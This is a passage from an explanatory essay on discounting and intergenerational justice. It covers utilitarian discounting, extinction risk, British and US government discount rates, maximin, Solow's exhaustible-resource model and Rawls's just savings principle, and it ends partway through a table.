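The most technical argument comes from the economist Tjalling Koopmans. In 1960 he studied rankings of endless streams of welfare that can compare any two streams, do not change abruptly when a stream changes very slightly, and always place one stream above another if it is better at some time and never worse. He found that any such ranking must give some extra weight to earlier welfare. Arrow called this a "crushing answer" to those who would treat all generations alike.

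Koopmans's results are weaker grounds for discounting future welfare than they appear. He was mainly concerned with a single consumer planning ahead, and Chichilnisky and colleagues report that Peter Diamond, who worked with him on the later results, thought these results should not be applied to the welfare of future generations. Dasgupta also replies, in what Greaves considers perhaps the most powerful response, that even if the mathematics does require a positive discount rate on welfare (δ), any positive number will do. A rate of 10^−100 per cent a year would satisfy the theorem without affecting any decision.

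Arrow's other argument was that impartiality seems to require excessive saving. Greaves notes that this objection is stronger than the familiar one that utilitarianism requires the rich to give nearly everything to the poor, because the saving benefits people who are already richer than those making the sacrifice.

The Ramsey equation shows how much discounting it would take to help. Suppose again that capital earns 5% a year and η is 2. On the best path, the return on capital equals r, so 5% = δ + 2g. Consumption and capital both grow at g, so the share of income that people save is g divided by 5%.

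| δ | Growth, g | Share of income saved | Weight of welfare in 100 years |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 2.5% | 50% | 1 |
| 1% | 2% | 40% | 0.37 |
| 2% | 1.5% | 30% | 0.14 |
| 3% | 1% | 20% | 0.05 |

We would have to count the welfare of people born a century from now at about a twentieth of our own to bring saving down to an ordinary 20%. That is a large discount to accept for a lower saving rate, and it would also apply to decisions unrelated to saving, such as whether to leave a poison in the ground. The η of 5 mentioned earlier has the same effect on saving without changing δ. Faster technical progress may also lower the saving rate. Cowen and Parfit would rather reject the duty to maximize, as Arrow's permission does, than discount later welfare.

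Dasgupta is more sympathetic to discounting. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he explains that productive capital already gives later generations an advantage, and a positive δ might be a fair way to offset this. But in an economy that depends on an exhaustible resource, a positive δ can make it optimal for consumption to fall towards zero. Following Koopmans, he concludes that nobody should choose δ before seeing how it affects the generations in a particular economy. This advice is sensible if δ is a device for producing acceptable results. But Ramsey would have said that δ was a claim about what people's lives are worth, and the truth of such a claim cannot vary between economies.

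Mogensen and Arrow both used the special concern that people have for their own children to defend giving later generations less weight. But this concern does not decline at a steady rate, whereas a constant δ reduces the weight of welfare by the same proportion every century, for ever. Most people care more about their children than about their great-grandchildren, but hardly anyone cares more about strangers born in 2500 than about strangers born in 2600. Special concern would also give a government reason to count foreigners alive today for less than its own citizens, and the Ramsey equation has no term for that. Greaves reports that critics prefer a separate permission to favour one's family. This seems the better way to account for special concern, because the permission can vary with people's actual attachments.

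People's impatience in their own lives does not justify governments in discounting later welfare, although some argue that it does. A person who spends her savings at 30 and is poor at 70 bears the consequences herself, whereas a government that discounts later welfare treats one person's life as less important than another's.

### The chance that nobody will be there

Stern discounted later welfare at a rate (δ) of 0.1% a year only because posterity might not exist. This was the one exception Sidgwick allowed to counting welfare equally whenever it occurs.

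Suppose humanity has a constant chance, h, of dying out each year. Its chance of surviving t years is then (1 − h)^t. A utilitarian who maximizes expected welfare multiplies the welfare of people living in year t by that probability and adds up the results. With h at 0.1%, welfare a hundred years from now gets a weight of 0.90, and welfare a thousand years from now gets 0.37. Arithmetically, this is the same as pure time discounting with δ equal to h.

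Extinction discounting and pure time discounting differ in how they treat people who do live. Under extinction discounting, a child born in 2126 counts for as much as a child born today, and we discount only for the chance that humanity will have died out by then. If we learned for certain that humanity would survive until 2126, the extinction discount on everyone born before then would disappear, but a pure time discount would remain.

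Chichilnisky and colleagues justify this idea with a thought experiment about fairness. An impartial person chooses a policy without knowing which member of society she will be, with an equal chance of being each of them. If there are infinitely many possible people, equal chances are impossible, because any positive probability added infinitely many times exceeds 1. Chichilnisky and colleagues therefore give each person an equal chance *on condition that* her generation comes into existence. The chances can then add up to 1 if and only if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite. With h at 0.1% and a constant number of births each year, the expected number equals a thousand years' worth of births. If births grew by 1% a year for ever, it would be infinite, because the population would grow faster than the chance of survival shrank.

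They also assume that welfare has an upper and a lower limit. Under these assumptions, the weighted sum is always finite, and a utilitarian can rank endless futures while treating every actual life alike. This answers Koopmans, but it barely reduces excessive saving. In the example above, a δ of 0.1% reduces the share of income saved from 50% to 49%.

The size of h is also a problem. The proof assumes that human action cannot noticeably change the risk, and its examples are asteroids, supervolcanoes, gamma-ray bursts and the ageing of the sun. But the risk from natural dangers cannot be as high as 0.1% a year, because at that rate our species would have had about one chance in 22,000 of lasting even ten thousand years, and it has lasted far longer. Most of a risk as high as Stern's would have to come from things people do, such as fighting wars, and could do less. A government that used 0.1%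 as a fixed discount rate would be taking as given a danger that it should be trying to reduce. If it reduced that danger, the future would deserve more weight than the calculation had given it.

### What experts recommend and governments use

Experts disagree about δ. Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje surveyed more than 200 experts for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018). The most common answer for pure time discounting was zero, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%. The experts agreed more about r. The median recommendation was 2%, and over three-quarters found that rate acceptable, although most had not used the simple Ramsey equation to reach their own figure. In 2023 the same researchers compared economists with philosophers and found that the two professions agree on climate policy paths, but for different reasons.

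The British government cut its headline discount rate from 3.5% to 3% in the autumn of 2026, after a review by two of the researchers behind the expert survey, according to the University of York (2026). Government departments must follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), a frequently revised guide to appraising public spending, which had used 3.5% since 2003. That figure combined a δ of 0.5%, an η of 1, expected growth of 2% and 1% for catastrophic risk.

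In that review, *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended a growth rate of 1.5% and an η of 1.25. They subtracted half a percentage point because savings would be very valuable if a rare economic disaster made later people poor. This gives 1.875%, which they rounded up to 2% after comparing it with bond yields and the survey evidence. They then added 1 percentage point because ordinary public projects tend to pay off most when people are already doing well. For projects that pay off in bad times, such as preparing for a pandemic, they proposed a rate of 1.5%.

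They left δ at 0.5%, while admitting that good evidence about it is scarce. To keep the moral disagreement out of the rate, they proposed that departments publish the undiscounted costs and benefits, year by year, of projects that affect distant generations, so that people can discuss fairness separately. This is a good proposal, because a minister who sees only a present value cannot tell whether a cost is small or just far in the future.

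British discount rates are also lower for the more distant future. According to HM Treasury, the rate under the old rules dropped to 3% after 30 years and to 2.5% after 75. Freeman and Groom proposed 2.5% and 2.25% instead. A loss of 1,000,000 in a hundred years would be worth about 78,000 today on their full schedule, compared with about 51,000 on the old one.

Weitzman showed in 1998 that uncertainty about the right discount rate justifies using a lower rate for the more distant future. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. One unit in a hundred years is then worth either 0.370 or 0.008 today, with an average of 0.189, which is the value a constant rate of 1.7% would give. Over ten years, the equivalent constant rate is 2.8%. The further ahead we look, the less the 5% case contributes to the average, so the equivalent rate falls towards 1%.

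In 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget replaced its long-standing discount rates of 3% and 7% with a main rate of 2%. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a return to the earlier guidance, under which officials are expected to use both rates. The 7% rate represents the return on private capital, and the 3% rate represents how people trade present against future consumption. At 7%, a loss of 1,000,000 a century from now is worth about 1,150 today.

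### A dispute among people who add up

Pure time discounting changes the ranking of the four policies only for someone who adds up welfare. Suppose each generation comes 30 years after the one before. If the discount rate δ is below about 1.8% a year, Save still has the largest discounted total. Between 1.8% and 2.2%, Gain comes first, as critics of sum-ranking would like. Above 2.2%, Spend comes first. A discount rate high enough to spare the first generation its sacrifice is therefore nearly high enough to let it live at the expense of the others, and Arrow's permission had the same problem.

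Followers of maximin, strict egalitarians and libertarians don't need δ, because none of them ranks the policies by a sum. Supporters of the priority view add up weighted benefits, so they have to decide whether a benefit's weight should also depend on when it occurs.

Like Sidgwick, Rawls opposed discounting later welfare. In *A Theory of Justice* he argued that it lets the living exploit their position in time. He accepted that discounting could reduce the sacrifices utilitarianism requires of poor early generations, but he thought a theory that needs this correction probably began from the wrong conception of justice.

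## Maximin: protecting the worst-off generation

Maximin avoids the sacrifices that utilitarianism requires of early generations, and it does so without discounting. It ranks each welfare stream by its lowest entry alone. The lowest entry is 10 under Hold and Gain, 7 under Save and 4 under Spend, so Hold and Gain tie for first, Save comes third and Spend comes last.

The tie is hard to accept, because Gain makes the second and third generations better off than Hold does without making the first worse off. Leximin, which Suga and Udagawa (2007) set out in *Axiomatic Re-examination of the Maximin Principle in Arrow-Dasgupta Economy*, breaks the tie. We sort each stream from lowest to highest and compare the lowest entries. If those are equal, we compare the next lowest, and so on until we find a difference. Hold and Gain both start with 10, but Gain has 11 in second place where Hold has 10,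 so Gain is better. Save and Spend rank below both because their lowest entries are less than 10.

Neither rule weighs a loss to the worst-off against gains to others. Suppose a policy took 0.01 units from the first generation, instead of the 3 that Save takes, and raised every later generation to 100. The stream (9.99, 100, 100) would still rank below Hold. A defender can say that people who are already the worst off should not have to give up welfare to make others richer. That reply is strong when they would lose 3 units, but much weaker when they would lose only 0.01.

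### Why the poorest generation must not save

In the earlier two-generation case, each generation starts with 10 units and each unit saved yields 1.5. If the first generation saves one unit, it consumes 9 and the second consumes 11.5, so the lowest level falls from 10 to 9. If the first could instead consume an extra unit at the second's expense, the levels would be 11 and 8.5, so the lowest would fall to 8.5. Maximin therefore forbids both saving and dissaving here, which looked like the strangest combination of verdicts when we listed the possibilities.

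As η rises, utilitarianism approaches the same answer. The first generation saved 0.55 units when η was 3. It would save 0.16 if η were 10 and 0.016 if η were 100.

More generations make no difference. As HET Website's *Intertemporal Justice* explains, maximin ignores whatever they gain, because they are already better off.

Population growth and technical progress can change how much maximin requires a generation to save. If the population grows, the first generation has to invest enough to equip the additional people, or its successors will be poorer than it is. With growth of 1% a year and capital worth three years' output, this takes 3% of output. Technical progress has the opposite effect. Suppose inventions will give the second generation 13 units instead of 10. The first should then run down 1.2 units of capital, so that both generations end up with 11.2. Maximin here requires the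 first generation to leave its successors less capital because it expects inventions that nobody has made yet.

The no-saving result is most troubling for a poor society. Simmons (1975) writes in *Intertemporal Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* that an economy that starts in poverty is "doomed to poverty". Maximin would forbid a society living just above subsistence from consuming 5% less for one generation, even if that could double the income of all its descendants. This is why Rawls refused to apply maximin between generations.

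Others have tried to keep maximin while allowing saving. *Sustainable growth* (Asheim, 2016) discusses the economist John Roemer's view that each generation has a right to be as well off as later ones but may choose not to enforce it. No generation may waive its successors' rights, so saving is permitted but dissaving is not. Roemer and his co-authors look for the highest starting level of wellbeing from which wellbeing can grow at a chosen rate for ever.

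That growth requires earlier generations to consume less, as a simple example shows. Suppose the first generation inherits 30 units, and whatever each generation saves grows by half before the next receives it. If the first generation consumes 10, the remaining 20 grow back to 30, and every generation can consume 10 for ever. If wellbeing, measured by consumption, is to rise by 10% each generation, the first can consume only 8, and consumption will not exceed 10 until the fourth.

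Roemer's answer fits our ordinary view of parents who go without for their children. But a generation can't waive a right the way one person can, because a parliament that votes for growth also lowers the living standard of poor people who voted against it.

### When parents care about their children

Maximin can also permit saving if parents' concern for their children counts as part of the parents' own welfare, because saving then need not make the first generation worse off. Rawls had suggested that people choosing principles of justice might think of themselves as representing family lines, and Arrow built a model on that idea in 1973.

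Suga and Udagawa describe Arrow's model in full. In it, unconsumed capital grows by a fixed factor, here 1.5. Suppose that a generation's welfare is the logarithm of its own consumption plus 0.8 times the logarithm of its child's. Because 0.8 times 1.5 is more than 1, a parent whose consumption equals the child's gains by saving a little more. The parent prefers the child to consume 1.2 times as much as the parent does.

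Arrow proved that consumption on the maximin path then rises and falls in a saw-tooth pattern. With 30 units at the start, the first generation consumes 9.26 and the second 11.11, and the pattern repeats for ever. The first generation saves a little extra to give its children a better life. The second consumes the extra and leaves 30 units, so the third starts where the first did. Counting their concern for their children, all generations are better off than if everyone consumed 10. The odd-numbered generations are as well off as if everyone consumed 10.04, and the even-numbered ones as if everyone consumed 10.25.

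Arrow doubted that the pattern was just. The second generation lives better than the third only because of its place in the sequence. Later generations also tend to depart from the plan. When the second generation inherits its 31.11 units, it can apply maximin again, with itself as the first generation. It then consumes 9.60 instead of 11.11 and saves more for its own child. If every generation revises the plan in this way, consumption grows by 3.7% a generation. The original first generation gave up consumption so that its child could consume 11.11, but the child consumes only 9.60. The first generation therefore ends up as well off as if everyone consumed 9.41, which is worse than if nobody had saved anything extra.

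Dasgupta (1974), in *On some problems arising from Professor Rawls' conception of distributive justice*, took up the same problem. As Simmons describes the approach, Dasgupta looked for saving rates that no generation would want to change, given what the others save. Such a plan is stable, but it can be bad. In our example, each generation would save four-ninths of what it has, but keeping capital intact requires saving two-thirds, so consumption falls by a third every generation.

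The plan is also wasteful. If the first generation saved one more unit and its child consumed all 1.5 units that resulted, both would be better off and nobody would be worse off. But the child would want to pass on four-ninths of the gift, which the parent does not value and cannot prevent.

The economist Guillermo Calvo argued in 1978 that much of the problem came from cutting off parents' concern after a fixed number of generations. If parents instead care about their child's whole welfare, including the child's concern for its own children, a weight of 0.8 on the child implies a weight of 0.64 on the grandchild, and so on through all later generations. Under maximin, the first generation now consumes only 6, and consumption grows by 20% a generation. Each generation starts out richer than the one before, so the first remains the worst off and its successors have no reason to depart from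 the plan.

The table compares consumption under all these plans, which start with the same 30 units.

| Plan | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No parental concern | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Arrow's saw-tooth | 9.26 | 11.11 | 9.26 | 11.11 |
| Saw-tooth, revised by every generation | 9.26 | 9.60 | 9.96 | 10.33 |
| Dasgupta's stable saving rates | 16.67 | 11.11 | 7.41 | 4.94 |
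| Calvo's endless concern | 6.00 | 7.20 | 8.64 | 10.37 |

Endless concern for later generations does not guarantee a stable plan in every economy. HET Website gives the example of a plan that makes the second and third generations rich and later ones poorer. The first generation may like the plan because the poverty is far off, but the third is much closer to it and may prefer to change the plan. Calvo showed that a standard growth model avoids this problem. Leininger (1985), in *Rawls' Maximin Criterion and Time-Consistency*, solved a more general case and found that later generations may or may not want to revise the best plan, which partly overturned an earlier result. Asheim is more favourable to Calvo's rule. In all three standard growth models he tested, it allowed growth without leaving any later generation worse off than the present one.

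These repairs all depend on how much parents care about their children. If the weight in our example were 0.6 instead of 0.8, a unit saved would be worth only 0.9 of a unit consumed, and Calvo's rule would hold consumption at 10. Simmons thought it rather serious that saving drops to zero without altruism, since altruism is not well enough established to support a theory of justice. Basing a generation's duty to save on its affection for its children also raises a moral difficulty, because a callous generation would then have less of a duty than a loving one.

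Parental concern must also enter the calculation in the right place. HET Website points out that if we multiply later welfare by a discount factor and then maximize the *smallest* of the resulting numbers, the discount helps later generations. It therefore adds to the burden on the living, which economists use discounting to lighten. Suppose a father and son share a cake, each would get 100 units of welfare from the whole of it, and the father counts his son's welfare at 80%. To make his own welfare equal to his son's discounted welfare, he has to give his son 56% of the cake. If ten generations share it on the same terms, the first gets 3% and the last 22%.

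### An economy that runs on an exhaustible resource

So far, each generation could keep the next as well off as itself by handing on the capital it received. That is not enough if production uses up something irreplaceable, such as oil. *Intergenerational equity and exhaustible resources* (Solow 1973, published 1974) examines what maximin would require in such an economy.

Solow assumed that output in a year, Q, depends on the stock of capital, K, and on the amount of the resource used in that year, R:

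Q = K^α R^β

Here α and β measure how strongly output responds to capital and to the resource. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, then 1% more capital raises output by about 0.3%, and using 1% more of the resource raises it by about 0.1%. The population is constant, capital never wears out, and there is no technical progress. The total amount of the resource is S, and extracting it costs nothing.

Because the stock is finite, yearly use has to fall towards zero. Capital must then grow for ever to keep output constant. Solow proved that some positive level of consumption can last for ever if and only if α exceeds β.

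Mitra, Asheim and colleagues (2012) show how to reach this result in *Characterizing the Sustainability Problem in an Exhaustible Resource Model*. Suppose a society wants to consume C every year. It invests the rest of its output, Q − C, so it builds (Q − C)/R units of capital for each of the R units of the resource it uses. Since the resource is limited, it should make this ratio as large as possible.

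At any moment, one more unit of the resource would add βQ/R to output, and all of that could go into capital. If this is more than the current average of (Q − C)/R, using more of the resource raises the average. If it is less, using less raises it. The average is therefore highest when the two are equal:

Q − C = βQ

The right-hand side is the amount of the resource used, R, multiplied by what its last unit adds to output, βQ/R. Economists call this product the resource rent, which the owners of the resource would earn in a competitive market. The society should invest exactly this amount and consume everything else. This is Hartwick's rule, which John Hartwick published in 1977. Under it, the income from oil wells and mines is invested in machines and buildings.

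To find the highest consumption that can last, we need to know how much of the resource the plan uses in total. If C is constant, Hartwick's rule makes Q constant too, at C/(1 − β). Rearranging the formula for output gives the resource needed each year as R = Q^(1/β) K^(−α/β). Investment is βQ a year, so building one more unit of capital uses up R/(βQ) units of the resource. We add this up over all the units of capital that the society will ever build, from its initial K to infinity, and get

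Total resource needed = Q^((1−β)/β) K^(−(α−β)/β) / (α − β)

The total is finite only if α exceeds β. Otherwise the resource needed for each new unit of capital falls too slowly as capital grows, and any stock runs out. If α does exceed β, we set the total equal to S, solve for Q and multiply by 1 − β:

C = (1−β) [S(α−β)]^(β/(1−β)) K^((α−β)/(1−β))

With α at 0.3, β at 0.1, and 100 units each of capital and the resource, output is 3.88 a year. The society invests 0.39 and consumes 3.49. Its capital grows by the same amount every year, and its use of the resource shrinks.

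| Year | Capital | Resource left | Resource used per year | Consumption |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.776 | 3.49 |
| 100 | 139 | 52 | 0.290 | 3.49 |
| 1,000 | 488 | 4.2 | 0.0067 | 3.49 |

Maximin thus permits the living to use up nearly half of the resource in a century, as long as they leave enough capital in its place. The mix of goods that each generation inherits changes, but all generations can live equally well. Mitra and colleagues note that in the very long run the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon dioxide without serious climate change is also an exhaustible resource, so such models apply to more than fuel and minerals.

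Investing the rents is not sufficient by itself. If the same society produced 5 units a year instead of 3.88, invested 0.5 and consumed 4.5, it would be following Hartwick's rule exactly. Consumption would stay constant for about eleven years, but then the resource would be gone and production would stop. A government that invests all its oil revenue can therefore sustain its way of life only if it also begins at a level of consumption that the stock can support.

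The poor society starts with 1 unit of capital instead of 100 and the same stock of the resource. The highest consumption it can sustain is 1.26, and under maximin every later generation stays at that level. Leximin gives the same result, because the constant path in Solow's economy is already efficient, so any gain for one generation has to come from another.

### Three rules in Solow's economy

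Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal showed in 1974 that a utilitarian who discounts later welfare would instead choose a path on which consumption eventually falls towards zero, even though the society could have kept it constant. *The Malleability of Undiscounted Utilitarianism* notes that this happens at any constant positive discount rate.

This follows from the Ramsey equation, under which consumption on a utilitarian's best path grows only while the return on capital is higher than the pure discount rate, δ. To keep output from falling as the resource dwindles, capital has to grow faster than output, which steadily lowers the return on capital. On the path in the table, one more unit of capital adds 1.16% of its value to yearly output at the start, 0.84% after a century and 0.24% after a thousand years. Once the return drops below δ, as it eventually does, a planner who discounts prefers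 to consume more now and leave less.

The decline may be slow. With δ at 2% and η at 2, consumption in our example eventually falls by 0.25% a year, halving about every 280 years. A lower positive δ slows the decline but doesn't stop it. This complicates Dasgupta's reply to Koopmans that a tiny enough discount rate would leave every decision unchanged. In Solow's economy, even a rate of 10^−100 per cent would eventually reduce consumption to almost nothing, though only after an unimaginably long time.

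A utilitarian who does not discount chooses the other extreme, a path on which consumption rises without limit because the return on capital is always above zero. Consumption has to start below 3.49, because a path that started at 3.49 and then rose would use more than the available stock. Early generations again consume less so that later ones can consume more.

This best path exists only if η is greater than (1−β)/(α−β), which is 4.5 in our example and higher than nearly all the estimates of η that economists use. At lower values the undiscounted sum has no best path because saving more always helps someone later on, which is much the same reason that Gale's cake has no best division. When η is 5, a best path exists, but consumption on it eventually grows so slowly that it doubles only when the time since the start has grown about thirteenfold.

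Maximin compares well with the other approaches here. Discounting impoverishes distant generations, and refusing to discount either burdens the early ones or gives no answer, while maximin gives every generation 3.49. However, much of this success comes from starting with plenty of capital. People who start with 1 unit of capital and live on 1.26 under maximin might reasonably prefer some growth, which the undiscounted path would provide.

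Asheim examines rules that fall between maximin and ordinary discounting. One of them, sustainable discounted utilitarianism, discounts the welfare of later people only if they are better off than those alive now. A society following it has a reason to save while the returns are good, but must not let its descendants become poorer than itself. Asheim found that the rule permits growth and prevents decline both in Solow's economy and in two simpler ones. It therefore deals with the worst results of both maximin and ordinary discounting. But it gives equal welfare unequal weight, depending on which generation turns out to be richer.

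### Whether capital can replace the resource

These results all assume that capital can substitute for the resource without limit. In the first year of the constant path, the society gets 5 units of output from each unit of the resource. After a century it must get 13, and after a thousand years 582. Solow's formula allows this because enough capital can always make up for having less of the resource, as long as some is left.

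Ecological economists such as Herman Daly reject the assumption. They argue that capital and natural resources mostly work together, so more fishing boats are useless once the fish are gone. Building and running machines also uses up some of the materials and energy they are meant to replace. If that is right, a generation that burns the oil and leaves factories behind has not compensated its successors.

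Solow knew that his result depended on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. He set it to exactly 1, and Mitra and colleagues report his reason. If the elasticity is constant and above 1, the economy can produce without the resource, so running out is not a problem. If it is constant and below 1, the output from each unit of the resource has a ceiling. A finite stock can then produce only a finite total, which cannot sustain any positive level of consumption forever. A value of 1 is the only constant elasticity at which production requires the resource but output per unit of it has no ceiling.

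The elasticity need not be constant. Dasgupta and Heal found in 1979 that the outcome depends on its value as the amount of the resource per unit of capital approaches zero. This makes the dispute hard to settle with evidence, because economists can estimate how firms respond when oil becomes a third more expensive, but no economy has yet run on a hundredth of the oil per machine that we use today.

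If even 1% of capital wore out each year, Solow's economy could not sustain any positive level of consumption for ever. Capital would have to keep growing while output stayed the same, and replacing worn-out capital would eventually take more than the society produced. Technical progress could offset this by raising the output from each machine and each barrel of oil. Solow's model leaves out both depreciation and technical progress, and nobody knows which would have the stronger effect over several centuries.

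Solow continued to defend substitution. In a later talk, *Sustainability*, he argued that leaving the world exactly as we found it is not feasible, and that we owe the future a general capacity to live well but don't have to preserve each particular thing. This is persuasive for copper or oil, which people want only for their uses. It's less persuasive for a stable climate or fertile soil, for which we know of no substitute on the necessary scale. A follower of maximin who doubts that one will appear has to include such things in the minimum that every generation must pass on, no matter how many factories it also leaves.

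## Rawls's just savings principle

Arrow and Solow applied maximin to generations, but Rawls favoured the worst off only among people alive at the same time. His theory has two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as free speech and the right to vote. The second requires fair equality of opportunity and allows inequalities of income and wealth only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Rawls called this last condition the difference principle.

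Inequality between contemporaries can help the people at the bottom. If surgeons earn more, more people may train as surgeons, and poor patients may get better treatment. But wealth in 2200 cannot help someone who was poor in 1800. Rawls therefore thought that the difference principle did not fit the question of saving, and that applying it would seem to rule out saving altogether, as maximin does.

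Rawls gave saving a separate principle. Picchio (2024), in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*, ranks basic liberties first, followed by fair opportunity, just savings, and then the difference principle. A government may keep raising benefits for the poor until it can no longer make the required savings, or until the taxes do so much damage that the poor become worse off.

### Why the parties would refuse to save

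Rawls tested principles with a thought experiment, the original position, in which people he called the parties choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know the general facts of economics and psychology, but not their own class, talents or idea of a good life, how rich their society is, or which generation they belong to. Each party wants as large a share as possible of what Rawls called primary goods, such as income, liberties and opportunities, and takes no interest in how the others fare. Since they cannot tell which principle would favour them, they have to choose one they could accept in any position.

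This device does not work for saving because the parties know that they are contemporaries. Rawls refused to imagine an assembly of everyone who will ever live, which he said would "stretch fantasy too far". In *The good news about just saving*, Mogensen gives a clearer reason to avoid such an assembly. The choice of a savings principle affects who will be born, so nobody can say in advance who belongs in the assembly.

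Suppose saving makes a generation 1 unit poorer, and its predecessors' saving makes it 3 units richer. The table shows what the parties' own generation ends up with.

| | Predecessors saved | Predecessors did not save |
|---|---:|---:|
| The parties' generation saves | 12 | 9 |
| It saves nothing | 13 | 10 |

The parties cannot change what their predecessors did. In either column, the parties are 1 unit better off if they save nothing, so self-interested parties would agree that nobody has a duty to save.

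### Rawls's two answers

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls changed the parties' motivation by treating them as heads of families who care about at least some people in the next generation. If everyone in each generation has someone in the previous one who cares about them, these ties connect all generations. The parties look for a saving rate that would seem fair both to parents and to children, by balancing what they would set aside for their children at a given level of wealth against what they would feel entitled to claim from their own parents. Because Rawls attributes this concern to the hypothetical parties, actual generations have the same duty to save whether or not they care about their descendants, unlike in Arrow's model of parental concern.

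D. Clayton Hubin, Brian Barry and Jane English all criticised this answer in the 1970s. English objected, in a line Picchio quotes, that the solution was "built into the premises of the theory". The parties agree to save because Rawls makes them want to. The assumption also conflicts with his own view that a theory of justice should not rely on extensive ties of natural sentiment. It also gives little protection against harms that take centuries to appear. People who care about their children and grandchildren may not mind a harm that first affects the tenth generation, and by the time the victims' parents are alive, it may be too late to prevent it.

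In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls dropped the assumption and made the parties self-interested again. They must now choose the principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Nagel and Parfit had suggested this to him in 1972, and English reached the same idea independently. Under this condition, either every generation in the table saves and the parties get 12, or none saves and they get 10, so they choose to save.

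This is an improvement, since the parties no longer need to love anyone. But it assumes that earlier generations complied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Rawls left noncompliance to "non-ideal theory", the part of his theory that deals with people who break the rules, and it lists Dasgupta among the critics of this move. An actual generation may well have had wasteful ancestors, which would put it in the top right of the table with 9 units. Rawls's principle would still require it to save, though at a lower rate because it is poor.

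Mogensen finds the new condition unclear as well. If it requires the parties to choose the principle they would *most* like their predecessors to have followed, they will want those predecessors to have saved a great deal, and the duty to save becomes very demanding. They might also want their predecessors to have done whatever was necessary for the parties to be born, which would make any actual history of saving just. Rawls places no similar condition on the choice of his other principles, so this one may be as ad hoc as the family ties it replaced.

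Attas (2009), in *A Transgenerational Difference Principle*, defends the condition by appealing to a general requirement of Rawls's theory. This requirement excludes any principle that is reasonable to follow only when other people follow a different one. Mogensen replies that it does not exclude a principle of saving nothing, because the original argument was that saving nothing benefits a generation *whatever* other generations do.

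Mogensen proposes that the parties use evidential rather than causal decision theory. Causal decision theory tells people to choose the act that they expect to cause the best outcome, while evidential decision theory tells them to choose the act that they would be most pleased to learn they were going to choose. The parties' choice cannot affect what earlier generations saved, but it is evidence about it, because the parties know that all generations follow the principle they select. If they choose to save, they learn that their predecessors saved too, and can expect 12. If they choose not to, they learn that their predecessors did not save, and can expect 10.

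This interpretation also deals with the worry about birth. The parties are already certain that they exist, so their choice of principle can't give them any new evidence about this.

Mogensen argues that Rawls's own reasoning already depends on evidential decision theory. Rawls assumed that the parties can ignore the possibility of disagreement because they are all in the same situation and will reason alike. But one party's choice is only evidence that the others will agree, not a cause of their agreement. This is a good reply to followers of Rawls who may find it odd to base a duty to posterity on evidential decision theory, which many philosophers reject. However, it gives everyone else a further reason to doubt the original position.

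### From saving to preserving

Under the just savings principle, a society passes through two stages. In the first, each generation must add to the capital it inherited. The required saving rate is low while people are poor and rises as saving becomes easier. In the second stage, just institutions are secure, and people no longer have to add capital but must maintain those institutions and the material base that supports them. They may save more for grand projects, but justice does not require it.

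Rawls did not think that the second stage had to be one of great abundance. He thought that people want meaningful work in free association with others, and that beyond some point more wealth is more likely to hinder this than help. This makes the principle a form of the sufficiency view, where enough is whatever just institutions require. Rawls's society can therefore stop saving once it has secured those institutions, whereas Ramsey's has to continue because it saves to increase welfare, which can always rise a little further.

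How the principle applies to the four policies depends on whether just institutions are already secure, which the welfare numbers don't show. Suppose first that they are secure and that the stock handed on under Hold is enough to maintain them. Hold and Gain are then both acceptable. Save is optional, so the first generation does no wrong if it keeps its 3 units.

Spend is unjust if just institutions could not survive on the shrinking stock. If they could, the verdict depends on how we read Rawls. A duty to preserve just institutions would allow Spend. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Rawls also wanted each generation in the second stage to leave at least the equivalent of what it received, and that requirement would forbid Spend.

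Now suppose that just institutions do not yet exist, and that they need enough capital to support a welfare level of 12. Hold is then unjust, because it never reaches that level. Save reaches it in the second generation. If no other policy reached it, the first generation would have a duty to choose Save or something like it. But Gain also reaches it, in the third generation, and nobody has to give anything up. Rawls's principle requires progress towards just institutions, but it doesn't settle whether reaching them one generation sooner is worth 3 units of the first generation's welfare. Under Save, the further rise from 12 to 20 would be optional.

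Other philosophers judge saving in the second stage differently. Gosseries would forbid it, because any surplus should go to the least well off people now alive. As Picchio reports, Attas would allow it provided it benefits the least advantaged. Libertarians deny any duty to save at either stage.

### Whether early generations are still sacrificed

The first stage of Rawls's principle takes from the poor to benefit people who will be better off, as does the utilitarianism he criticised. He described the feeling that this is unfair as natural but misplaced, because benefits can flow only forwards in time, and a fact that nobody can alter is neither just nor unjust. However, people can choose how much the first generation has to give up, and Rawls himself said that justice concerns how institutions deal with facts that nobody can alter.

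*Are generational savings unjust?* (Gaspart and Gosseries, 2007) offers a better defence, which Gosseries summarises. For Rawls, basic liberties such as free speech and physical integrity take priority over the economic position of the worst off. If a society needs a certain level of wealth before its institutions can protect those liberties reliably, saving to reach that level may take priority over relieving poverty now. The argument needs evidence that democracies are more likely to remain democratic as they grow richer.

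Even with that evidence, the defence could imply that the first stage never ends. Additional wealth might always make democracy slightly safer, and if liberty has strict priority, even a tiny gain in safety would outweigh the needs of the poor. The defence therefore needs to specify how much security is enough.

The other weakness is that, according to Rawls in *A Theory of Justice*, the strict order of his principles often does not yet apply in the early stages of saving. Under the looser conception of justice that he allows at those stages, a society may give up some liberty for economic gains. So liberty may not have strict priority in a poor society, where the defence most depends on that priority. A defender can answer that the purpose of saving is to reach the stage at which liberty does come first. That is a good reason to save, but it does not show that the liberties of later people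 outrank the basic needs of those alive now.

Wall argues in *Just savings and the difference principle* that just savings rests on a priority for the worse off that large enough benefits to others can outweigh. If such benefits can justify a sacrifice by a poor generation, it is hard to see why they could never justify one by a poor contemporary, so the difference principle seems too strict. Picchio replies that the difference principle rests on reciprocity, which is possible between contemporaries but not between distant generations.

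The parties must also consider that they might be the first generation, which saves but gets nothing in return. Picchio compares three savings principles by the income each generation would have.

| Principle | First | Second | Third | Later |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No saving | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
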